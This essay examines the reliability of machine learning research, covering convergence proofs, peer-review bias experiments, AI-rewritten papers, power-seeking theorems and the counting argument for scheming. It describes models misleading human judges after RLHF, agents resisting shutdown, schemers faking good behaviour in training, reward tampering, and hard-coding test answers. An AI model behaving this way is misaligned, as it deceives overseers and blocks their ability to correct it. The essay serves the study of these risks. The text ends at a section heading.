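| Step | Slope | Ordinary gradient descent | Adam |
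|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | −1.05 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | +0.76 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | +0.97 |
| Total | +1 | −1 | +0.68 |

The large slope raises v just as it arrives, so Adam shrinks the one step that goes in the right direction. By the time the small slopes arrive, v has fallen, so Adam takes those steps at almost full size. Adam ends up at x = 1, the worst possible point. Reddi and colleagues proved that a counterexample exists for any fixed settings where β1 is less than √β2, including the usual 0.9 and 0.999.

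Reddi and colleagues also proposed a corrected method, AMSGrad, which uses the largest v so far, and their paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2018. Tran and Le then found a gap in the proof for AMSGrad (*On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, 2019). The proof replaces a setting that changes over time with its starting value. This step is valid only if certain terms are never negative, but some can be negative. The original Adam proof and proofs in three other papers have the same gap. Twelve days after Tran and Le's paper appeared, Reddi and colleagues published a revised proof that kept their main conclusion with a slightly weaker bound. Having a computer verify every step of the proofs would have exposed both faults.

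*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) proved that for every fixed choice of β1 and β2, there is a problem on which Adam fails, even if the gradients never exceed 3. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every fixed problem has settings with which Adam converges to or near a point where the gradient is zero. The results are compatible because the failures involve choosing a problem after the settings are fixed, whereas engineers choose settings for a problem they already have.

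The original Adam paper has almost 250,000 citations and won ICLR's Test of Time Award in 2025. This recognition correctly indicated that the method works, which researchers test every time they train a model with it. It was not evidence for the theorem, because Adam's users did not depend on the theorem. Adam is still more widely used than AMSGrad, which has stronger guarantees.

### Defences against adversarial examples

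Some errors are much less likely to show up when people use the work. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. Many papers have proposed defences against adversarial examples, reported high accuracy under attack and passed peer review, but other researchers later broke the defences with stronger attacks.

Defences often disabled the attack used to test them without making the model robust. Attackers usually follow the gradient to find the change that most increases the model's error. Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of every pixel to the nearest multiple of ten before the image reaches the model. A tiny change in brightness then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But misleading images still exist, and an attacker can look for them by calculating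 the gradient as if there were no rounding, altering the image accordingly, and checking whether it fools the complete system.

A paper may claim that a model resists every attack of a given strength when its experiments tested only a few. The claim doesn't follow from those experiments, even if the reported accuracy reproduces perfectly. Reviewers who judged the reported experiments could easily miss this, since finding the fault requires inventing an attack that isn't in the paper. Ordinary users would not notice either, unless someone attacked them.

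Researchers now expect a new defence to be tested against attacks designed specifically to defeat it. This has made evaluations more demanding, but a defence can still look strong because its authors did not attack it hard enough. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) lists critiques of work on machine learning security from 2017 to 2024, among other cases where results may be correct but are presented in a misleading way.

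Papers in neighbouring areas have won awards despite similar failures. An ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper claimed that training on a small synthetic dataset made from private data would protect privacy. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method was no more private than a naive alternative, and that the paper's proof assumed something stronger than its conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their cases because someone had contested them, so the cases do not show how often award-winning papers fail.

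Critiques also reach fewer readers than the papers they correct. One reply to a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the original. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the largest machine learning conferences generally have no process for attaching corrections to published papers or forcing a retraction, and they propose a conference track for refutations.

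## Experiments on persuasive presentation

Citation studies and error audits compare papers that differ in many ways at once. An experimenter can instead show readers the same work in two forms, for example with and without a famous author's name. The work is equally sound in both, so any consistent difference in approval must come from the presentation.

### Irrelevant mathematics and neuroscience

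Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether a meaningless equation makes research look better. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through an online labour market and asked them to rate the quality of two published studies from 0 to 100, based on their abstracts. One study was about food sharing among foragers, and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. For each participant, one randomly chosen abstract ended with an added sentence that presented an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". The sentence came from a paper on reaction times and had nothing to do with either study.

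The extra sentence raised ratings by an average of 4.7 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The table shows the gain by readers' field of training, with 95% intervals calculated from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | Readers | Average gain in rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
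| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Eriksson reports no effect among readers trained in medicine, but 16 people are too few to tell. The contrast between the mathematical fields and the humanities is better supported. The equation swayed people who had read over 100 research reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. A policy adviser with a humanities degree therefore has some reason to distrust the impression that a page of equations makes. Machine learning researchers would probably recognize that the equation was irrelevant, but they might still miss a wrong step in a relevant proof. The readers also earned $0.50 for about five minutes' work, and reviewers usually spend much longer.

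Adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation has a similar effect. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, and added irrelevant facts about the brain to some of each. The added facts made the explanations, especially the bad ones, more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscience experts, who sometimes found them less satisfying. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found the same effect in college students for both good and circular explanations. Brain images had no effect beyond that of the text.

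### Famous authors

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) varied only the author's name on a finance paper. Its real authors were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The main comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name could not influence who agreed to take part. Nobody had posted a draft online, so reviewers could not look up the authors.

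| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

Replacing Inoua's name with Smith's cut the share of reviewers who recommended rejection from 65% to 23%. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the paper's conclusions.

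A reviewer could defend giving weight to Smith's name, since it is evidence about the paper if Nobel laureates usually write sounder papers. But a reader who knows who wrote the paper has already taken that evidence into account, and would count it twice by treating the reviewer's approval as independent support.

The experiment used one paper and an extreme contrast in fame, and Smith and Inoua helped run it. Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua were also milder than those who accepted an anonymous one. When names were shown throughout, as at many journals, Smith had a statistically significant advantage over full anonymity, but Inoua's disadvantage was no longer significant.

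*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared two ways of reviewing ordinary submissions to a computer science conference. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Among papers that the reviewers without names rated equally good, seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A 30% chance of a favourable score would therefore rise to about 41% for a paper with a famous author and 47% for one from those companies. Average scores hardly differed between the two groups, so seeing the names seems to have shifted approval between papers without raising it overall.

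These estimates are less certain than Huber and colleagues' because reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to review. Reviewers who could see authors' names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured those from top institutions, so the two pairs of reviewers reading a paper may have differed in more than whether they saw the names. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) re-examined both the statistical test and this design, and warned that such an analysis can find a bias that does not exist.

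Other experiments have given weaker or mixed results. In 1982, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology papers to the same journals under invented names and institutions. Editors or reviewers recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. The study does not isolate the effect of prestige, because no comparison group of papers kept the original names and institutions. Reviewers disagree so much that some of the papers would probably have failed a second review anyway. Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at an economics journal to be reviewed with or without the authors' names hidden. Tomkins and colleagues report that hiding names made no significant difference for authors from the top or bottom institutions.

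Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a study in which hiding authors' names also made reviewers disagree more. Some of the agreement between reviewers who see names may come from a shared reaction to the author. However, UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) reports a field study at a conference on judgement and decision making that found minimal differences in reliability or validity between the two. Variation between individual reviewers was by far the largest effect in that study.

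ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS hide authors' names from reviewers, but many reviewers have already seen the preprint. Even without a preprint, software in earlier research could identify who wrote 40% to 50% of anonymous papers, and 80% when the author had at least 100 publications. Anonymity is therefore least effective for prolific authors, whose names are most likely to sway reviewers. Preprints, company reports and most forum posts show their authors' names, so prestige can probably influence how people receive AI safety and forecasting work more than it influences conference scores.

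### Planted errors

Reviewers can miss most of a paper's errors, so a famous name could help a flawed paper win approval. In a 1998 experiment at a general medical journal, Godlee and colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports did not significantly change that number.

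Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% overall. Some reviewers took a short course in reviewing between papers, in person or from a self-taught package, but the training had little effect.

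If each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding an error, three independent reviewers will all miss it 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Together they would miss about three of the nine major errors. Real reviewers probably miss more, because they all notice the same conspicuous errors.

Counting errors may understate how well reviewers judge a paper overall, since a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. Some verdicts did reflect what reviewers had found. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection had noticed that the assignment of patients to treatments was biased, compared with under 40% of the others. But every test paper had serious errors, so the experiment cannot show how often the same reviewers would have approved a sound one, which we would also need to know to calculate a likelihood ratio for approval.

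*Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (Medical Xpress, 2016) summarises an experiment in which Okike and colleagues sent reviewers for an orthopaedics journal an invented study containing five subtle errors. Some reviewers saw the names of its supposed authors, two past presidents of the surgeons' national academy. Among the 119 reviewers who took part, 87% of those who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. Those who saw the names also rated the methods more highly. Both groups found similar numbers of errors, so prestige raised approval without any sign that it made reviewers read less carefully.

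Reviewers can find fewer errors in a paper when its results are positive. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals read one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, gave its methods higher scores and found fewer errors in it. Reviewers might likewise scrutinise an AI safety paper less if it reports a striking new danger than if it reports a search that found none, but this experiment did not include AI papers.

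All four experiments took place at medical journals, and machine learning papers contain different kinds of errors. The better AI checkers found a larger share of the errors planted in machine learning preprints than the *BMJ* reviewers found in medical papers, but the papers and errors differ too much for a direct comparison.

### The influence of other reviewers

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether the first reviewer to speak in a discussion has too much influence (*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, 2020). They used 1,544 ICML 2020 papers whose reviewers had given different scores, chosen to include many borderline cases. For a random half, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order.

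Not everyone complied, but the reviewers who opened the discussion still differed greatly between the groups, having given an average score of 4.03 out of 6 in the first and 2.76 in the second. The first group had 21% of its papers accepted, compared with 25% in the second, although its rate should have been higher if openers swayed the other reviewers. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8 to +1 percentage points, so a favourable opener is unlikely to have raised the acceptance rate by more than about one point.

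This is good evidence against a large advantage for the first speaker. It is weak evidence about informational cascades, because the ICML reviewers had already written their own reviews and could read each other's, whoever spoke first. Scores for the same paper moved closer together during discussion, by about the same amount in both groups.

Seeing other people's opinions may matter more than the order in which they speak. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a randomised study by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) that found a strong social influence on experts' evaluations. They also cite an experiment on reviews of medical care in which discussion increased agreement within pairs of reviewers but not between pairs. The two 2021 NeurIPS committees showed much the same pattern.

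### Papers rewritten by AI

AI systems can now revise a paper's presentation without changing its experiments. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for a scoring guide that predicts citations, then repeatedly rewrites a paper to raise its score on that guide. They instructed the system to improve only the presentation and blocked it from editing tables of results.

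People with machine learning experience compared 364 papers with their rewritten versions, without knowing which was which, and chose the version they considered higher quality. Three people judged each pair. A majority preferred the rewritten version in 287 pairs (79%), and rewritten versions received 74% of the 1,092 individual votes. Nobody tested whether the judges could still find the errors in the version they chose.

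Rewording the papers raised the AI scorer's marks by more than the change seems to justify. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average score rose by 3.33 points for borderline papers and 2.98 for papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected. Only six of the 61 items in the published scoring guide are about writing and presentation. Even if all six had gone from 0 to 10, the average would have risen by only about one point. Better wording can also improve some other items, such as the discussion of limitations. But the guide also covers things a rewrite can't change, such as the quality of the data, so the scorer probably gave higher marks for substance because the writing had improved.

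The predicted gain in citations is much less convincing. The system was designed to raise the same score that measured its success, and nobody has compared the real citations of original and rewritten papers. The scoring guide may not predict citations well either. With the best model, its predictions of influential citations (those that engage substantially with a paper) were wrong by an average of 1.92. If the test papers were typical, predicting zero for every paper would give an average error of 2.07, the average number of such citations in the dataset.

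Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting could introduce subtle inaccuracies, and that authors and AI systems might game any measure that becomes a target. A rewrite can also overstate a paper's main claim without changing any of its numbers.

Training AI models on human approval can make their answers more convincing without making them more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes per item to judge computer programs and answers to reading questions produced by AI models. After training on human feedback, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of their incorrect outputs that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models were much weaker than today's and the judges were short of time, so these figures should not be applied to current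 models or expert reviewers.

In 2025 the company Sakana AI, with the organisers' agreement, submitted three papers written entirely by AI to a workshop at ICLR, and human reviewers scored one highly enough for it to be accepted. Three papers are too few to estimate an acceptance rate, and a high score does not show whether the paper was sound. Measuring how often reviewers accept unsound AI-generated papers would require a larger set that experts had checked independently.

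### Clear writing as evidence of careful work

A preference for clear papers may help reviewers pick sound ones. Authors who explain their methods well may also have thought about them more carefully, and clear writing makes errors easier to find.

This defence does not cover the experiments on mathematics, neuroscience or prestige. An irrelevant equation makes an abstract less clear, and a famous name does not change the text. The APRES comparison does involve clarity, but each pair of versions reported the same experiments, so it shows that presentation affects approval, not whether clearly written papers are usually sounder. To test that, one group of experts could rate the clarity of a random sample of papers while another group, unaware of those ratings, checked them for errors.

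A different experiment could test whether polish hides errors. Researchers would prepare each paper in plain and polished prose, with and without a planted error, and send each of the four versions to different reviewers. Suppose the error lowers the plain version's acceptance rate from 50% to 30%. If the polished version's rate falls from 60% to 40%, polish has raised approval without reducing the error's effect. If it falls only from 60% to 55%, polish has mostly hidden the error. Weisberg and colleagues' experiment had this structure, so they could tell that irrelevant neuroscience helped bad explanations most.

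Even if clear writing has been a useful sign of care, AI rewriting can make it less informative. Suppose that 60% of sound papers and 40% of unsound ones are clearly written, so clarity has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If AI tools raise those shares to 90% and 85%, the ratio falls to about 1.06. In the APRES experiment, clear rejections gained almost as much from rewriting as borderline papers, a pattern that would make the two shares converge. Clear prose is therefore probably better evidence of care in a paper from 2015 than in one from 2026.

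## The power-seeking theorems and the counting argument for scheming

Two well-known arguments for expecting AI to be dangerous rely on counting possibilities. The first is that power helps with most of the goals an AI system could have, so a capable system will probably seek it. The second is that more kinds of AI system would fake good behaviour in training than would behave well for its own sake, so training will probably produce a system that fakes it.

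In 2008, Steve Omohundro proposed that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, an idea now known as instrumental convergence. Sceptics replied that this projects human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to clarify the dispute with theorems.

### Power as average best achievable value

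Turner and colleagues model the world as a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, and the agent's action in each state determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives for each step it spends there. A reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t as much as the same reward now, where γ is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, a reward two steps away counts for a quarter as much. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most total discounted reward possible on average.

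Turner illustrates the theory with an example. The agent can take candy, which it then keeps forever, or wait. If it waits, it next chooses between a chocolate bar and a hug from a friend, and that choice is also permanent. Nobody knows the agent's reward function, so suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1.

When γ is close to 1, almost all the reward comes from the final state, so an optimal agent heads for whichever ending has the highest reward. Each of the three endings is equally likely to be the best, and the agent must wait to reach two of them, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. When γ is close to 0, only the next state matters, and candy and waiting are each optimal for half of reward functions.

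The power of a state, s, is the best value the agent can achieve from there, averaged over reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ) / γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step. When γ is close to 1 and the agent can choose among n endings, its power is the expected value of the highest of n random numbers, which is n / (n + 1).

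| Where the agent is | Endings it can still reach | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Candy, chocolate, hug | 3/4 |
| Waiting | Chocolate, hug | 2/3 |
| Candy | Candy | 1/2 |

One action seeks more power than another if it leads to a state with more power. Waiting seeks more power than taking candy and is also optimal more often, but the action that seeks more power is not always the one that is optimal more often. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions because it is a detour for the rest.

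### What the main theorem proves

The two-thirds figure depends on the assumption that rewards are random. If only candy ever had a reward, taking it would always be optimal. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each reward function with its rearrangements. Suppose candy is worth 10, chocolate 1 and the hug 0. There are six ways to assign these numbers to the three endings. Candy gets the 10 in two of them, so waiting is optimal in the other four.

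In the paper, a statement is true for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements make the statement true as make the opposite true. A tie therefore counts as "most". This count gives every rearrangement the same weight, however unlikely it is that anyone would build an AI system with those rewards.

The main theorem is about agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. A long-run outcome is the share of time the agent spends in each state. The theorem compares two sets of these outcomes, A and B. Suppose that swapping certain pairs of states turns every outcome in B into one in A, and that the outcomes in A and B share no states with the agent's other potentially optimal outcomes. Then, for most reward functions, the best outcome is in A at least as often as in B.

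The idea of the proof is to take any reward function whose best outcome is in B but not in A, and swap the rewards of the same pairs of states, which moves the best outcome into A. Every reward function that favours B therefore has a partner that favours A, and no two have the same partner, so at least as many reward functions favour A as favour B.

An agent that is permanently switched off stays in one state. If it could instead stay forever in any of ten other states, and all 11 have different rewards, shutdown is the best ending in one eleventh of the ways to rearrange those rewards among the states. With 1,000 alternatives, the share is one in 1,001. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at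 the expense of others. But they add that trained systems rarely follow optimal policies and their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### How later papers describe the result

The first version of the paper appeared online in December 2019 and the seventh in June 2021. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2021 and a sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, in 2022.

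The sequel extends the theory to agents that are not optimal. Its abstract summarises the earlier result as showing that in fully observable environments, "most reward functions have an optimal policy which seeks power". This omits the condition that the environment must have the right symmetries. Read literally, the summary is too strong, because the detour example is fully observable and seeking power there is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Claims often grow stronger as authors cite one another, and here it happened within a year, in a paper that shares an author with the original.

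The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists the 2021 paper among academic defences of the view that AI threatens human existence, although the paper does not reach that conclusion. Thorstad also credits the paper with inspiring several further theorems, but one of the works cited for this, almost certainly by mistake, is a 2020 handbook chapter on brain enhancement by a different Turner.

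### Ofer's warning and Turner's replies

In 2021 a critic writing as Ofer posted a long comment on the Alignment Forum about the paper's seventh version. After spending more than 40 hours reading, thinking about and discussing the paper, Ofer advised against citing it as a formal proof of a core alignment argument, even if a leading conference accepted it. Ofer counted about 19 non-trivial definitions but found no simple description of the environments the main claim covered and no explanation of why those environments mattered.

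Turner disagreed with nearly all of this, replying that the paper did not claim to prove a core alignment argument and already contained more caveats than most work in the field. Turner would not add more without a specific oversight to correct. Turner accepted the advice about citation but thought it was no longer necessary because the paper had changed so much in a year.

The changes between versions support both Turner and Ofer. The second version stated as a theorem that farsighted optimal agents usually acquire resources, but by the seventh this was only a conjecture. Turner had therefore corrected the most serious overstatement before Ofer commented. But Ofer pointed out that an influential critic of AI safety arguments had apparently taken an earlier version to formalise instrumental convergence, and that readers could still infer from the title that there was a proof.

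Ofer also found that the theorem doesn't apply to Pac-Man, the paper's illustration of why optimal agents avoid dying, if the ghosts move at random. In that case, no strategy makes the player certain to finish in any particular final state other than immediate death, so swapping states cannot turn death into one of the other outcomes. The published paper acknowledges that randomness can make the theorem's condition hard to meet.

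A smaller example shows that the conclusion itself can fail. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or stay on, and if it stays on, it ends up permanently in one of two rooms, each equally likely. Staying on is then worth the average of the two rooms' rewards. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the three final states in three ways. In two of these, shutdown is worth 1 and staying on is worth 0.5, so shutting down is optimal for most arrangements. Staying on leads to more possible endings but gives the agent no control over which one it gets. A Pac-Man player still has a lot of control when the ghosts move randomly, so the paper's informal conclusion about the game is probably right, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

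### Turner's later view

Turner came to see optimal policies as a misleading way to think about AI alignment. In practice, developers use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded actions more likely. Turner argues that reward determines the size of these adjustments and need not become the model's goal. If so, a theorem about agents that earn as much reward as possible may reveal little about trained models.

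Turner added disclaimers to the 2021 paper but remained proud of it and called it well written within its scope. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner jokes about being "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he wrote two papers on them. These views are consistent, since a theorem can be true of optimal policies even if optimal policies are the wrong thing to study.

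Some of these doubts predate the paper's publication. In a September 2021 interview with the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Turner called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for giving advanced AI the properties people want, and cited the theorems in support. He was criticising one way to design AI systems, whereas the later criticism is about whether the theorems describe the systems that developers actually train.

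### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad had listed five challenges to power-seeking theorems in a 2024 working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The June 2026 paper makes three objections to the work of Turner and colleagues. Thorstad argues that the case for an AI catastrophe requires more than the claim that power would help AI systems achieve their goals. Money would help most people achieve theirs, but few rob banks. The case also requires that many systems be likely to pursue power so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

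**The theorems do not show that AI systems would disempower people.** Thorstad says they are about avoiding shutdown, which matters mainly once an AI system is already trying to disempower people. Turner and colleagues also define power as the ability to achieve goals, so an agent could seek power in order to benefit humanity or save whales. Thorstad's reading is fair, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand when seeking power would disempower others. The best defence of the theorems is that resistance to shutdown is dangerous in itself. If a system whose only goal was to save whales prevented its operators from switching it off, they could not correct its mistakes. That makes the theorems relevant to safety, but it does not show that a catastrophe would follow.

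Thorstad argues that if the theorems were a good guide to what agents would do, the danger would be easy to remove. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it can only do things like count sheep. If there are 990 dream states and ten other endings, all with different rewards, Dreamland contains the best ending in 99% of the ways to rearrange those rewards. By the logic of the theorems, most optimal agents would choose to go there. Defenders of the theorems can accept this easy solution. If they reply instead that a sensible agent would treat all the dream states as more or less the same, then counting states was never a good guide to what agents would do.

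Dreamland works much better as a criticism of the counting than as a safety measure, because adding states to a diagram would not change what a trained model values. The best defence of the counting is that real goals depend on things like money, computer code and people, which vary far more outside Dreamland than inside it. This is plausible, but it relies on a claim about which goals AI systems will have, and the theorems were supposed to hold without one.

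**Counting rearrangements of an agent's preferences does not show what it will do.** Suppose someone can help an old woman cross the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and strongly prefers to help. Only a quarter of the ways to rearrange these four preferences put helping first, and adding more crimes to the list would lower that share. This doesn't make the person more likely to commit a crime, because upbringing and moral learning don't form preferences at random. Thorstad argues that AI training doesn't form them at random either.

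Turner and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They wrote in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and noted in their discussion that designers usually try to specify good rewards, although they may find it hard to avoid rewards that encourage harmful power-seeking. One could also reply that Thorstad assumes training instils values about as reliably as a good upbringing does, which many safety researchers doubt. Thorstad's evidence includes GPT-4o's answer that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, but a chatbot's answer to such a question is weak evidence of how a more capable system would act. The objection still succeeds against the theorems, because they include no model of training and so cannot show which reward functions are likely.

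### The counting argument for scheming

Scheming means behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses an argument that schemers are likely because there are so many possible kinds:

1. A system that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, because those goals have to produce the behaviour that training rewards.
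2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score well, provided that scheming is a good way to achieve it.
3. There are therefore more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring systems that do not scheme.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack the last step by applying the same reasoning to overfitting, in which a neural network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. There are many more ways for a network to overfit than to learn the general rule, so by this reasoning training should almost always produce overfitting, which is false.

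Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. A function picked at random from all those that answer the 992 training problems correctly would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any given new problem right. But the real network learned to solve problems it had not seen.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fail on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on other data, while ordinary training from the same part of the parameter space produced a network that was 98.5% accurate on new data. Networks that overfit therefore exist, but ordinary training did not produce one. Counting the possible networks is a poor way to predict the result of training unless one also knows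 which of them training is likely to produce.

### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed that counting functions is invalid but said this had never been the argument. His version counts programs instead. He imagines that training picks an endless random string of zeros and ones and runs it as a program. Short programs are much more common than long ones in this model, because each extra bit a program needs halves its share of the strings.

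This version avoids the overfitting problem. Storing 992 answers at 14.3 bits each takes about 14,000 bits. If a program that adds needs only 1,000 bits, it is more than 2^13,000 times as common as one that stores the answers. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

But passing this test doesn't show that schemers outnumber other programs, or that training a neural network is much like picking a random program. Hubinger accepted that the model is wrong in many ways and said researchers should replace it with whatever describes deep learning best. Belrose asked for a version of the argument based on existing mathematical models of how neural networks learn. Hubinger liked the idea but said it was hard to connect those models to something like deception.

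Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument. He says there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone gives a reason why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning once made overfitting seem likely. Carlsmith answers that it may have been reasonable to worry about overfitting before there was evidence that networks generalise well, and that this evidence does not show that scheming is unlikely.

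Carlsmith is right about this. The overfitting example shows that a count of functions is not evidence of scheming, but it does not show how likely scheming is. Belrose and Pope do offer some reasons to think it is unlikely. One is that networks tend to learn functions in which small changes to the input cause small changes to the output, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. This is weak evidence, since language models often give a completely different answer when a user changes a single word.

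### Evidence on reward-seeking

Experiments can test some of the critics' claims. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner wrote in 2024 that reinforcement learning had never produced an artificial system that intentionally sought to maximise its reward. Turner's doubts about scheming there applied to models with a lot of ordinary language training and only light reinforcement learning. In the comments, Turner agreed that training powerful systems for a very long time to achieve outcomes in many environments could be a very bad idea, because it might produce agents with broad goals.

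Varied training could favour such goals because it gives narrow tricks fewer chances to earn reward. If a model has 1,000 training rounds divided equally among ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in 100 rounds. With 100 environments, it can earn reward in only ten rounds, while a strategy that works everywhere, such as seeking reward, can still earn it in all 1,000. Unlike the counting arguments, this argument is about what training reinforces, but experiments would have to show whether real models learn this way.

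Turner responds to findings about "reward hacking" by saying that the term covers two behaviors. One is finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to a software test instead of solving the problem. The other is pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for example by altering the program that calculates it. Turner accepts that language models often do the first but says there is little sign of the second. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually gave a model opportunities to cheat, the model modified its own reward function in only eight of 33,000 trials.

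That experiment tested only tampering. A model could also choose actions because they earn reward, without touching the program that calculates it. Turner acknowledges that nobody knows how to test for this reliably, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. Turner still made a testable prediction that ordinary training will not produce reward-seekers. The prediction would be wrong if standard reinforcement learning produced a system that tried to influence its own reward signal and, across varied tasks, chose more reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time. Since 2022, Turner has come to think reward-seeking is more likely, partly because language models have already learned about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins.

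Reward-seeking is also different from scheming. A model whose only goal is a high score in training has no later goal to hide, so evidence of reward-seeking would weaken Turner's claim about reward but would not support the counting argument.

### Which level was in dispute

None of these critics found a wrong step in the published proofs. Ofer and Thorstad mainly questioned whether the theorems support the conclusions people draw from them. The same question applies to the counting argument, whose first three steps could be correct even if the fourth does not follow.

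Acceptance at NeurIPS is some evidence that the proofs are valid, but much weaker evidence about what advanced AI systems will do. Readers who cannot follow the proofs could easily confuse these two questions, much as the humanities graduates in Eriksson's experiment rated abstracts more highly when they included an irrelevant equation. The prediction that advanced AI systems will seek power could come true even if both arguments for it are unsound. Studies of what training does to models' motives can test this prediction more directly than further theorems about optimal policies.

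## Empirical AI papers re-examined after they became influential

Three pieces of AI research came under close scrutiny after they became influential, with different outcomes. Research on scaling laws for language models contained several errors, but its best-known recommendation held up. A study of AI in materials research lost the support of its author's university. Other teams replicated a surprising experiment in which narrow training made a model broadly malicious.

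Researchers re-examine papers that are famous, surprising or suspicious, so these three cases are not a random sample and do not indicate how often influential papers fail.

### The best size for a language model

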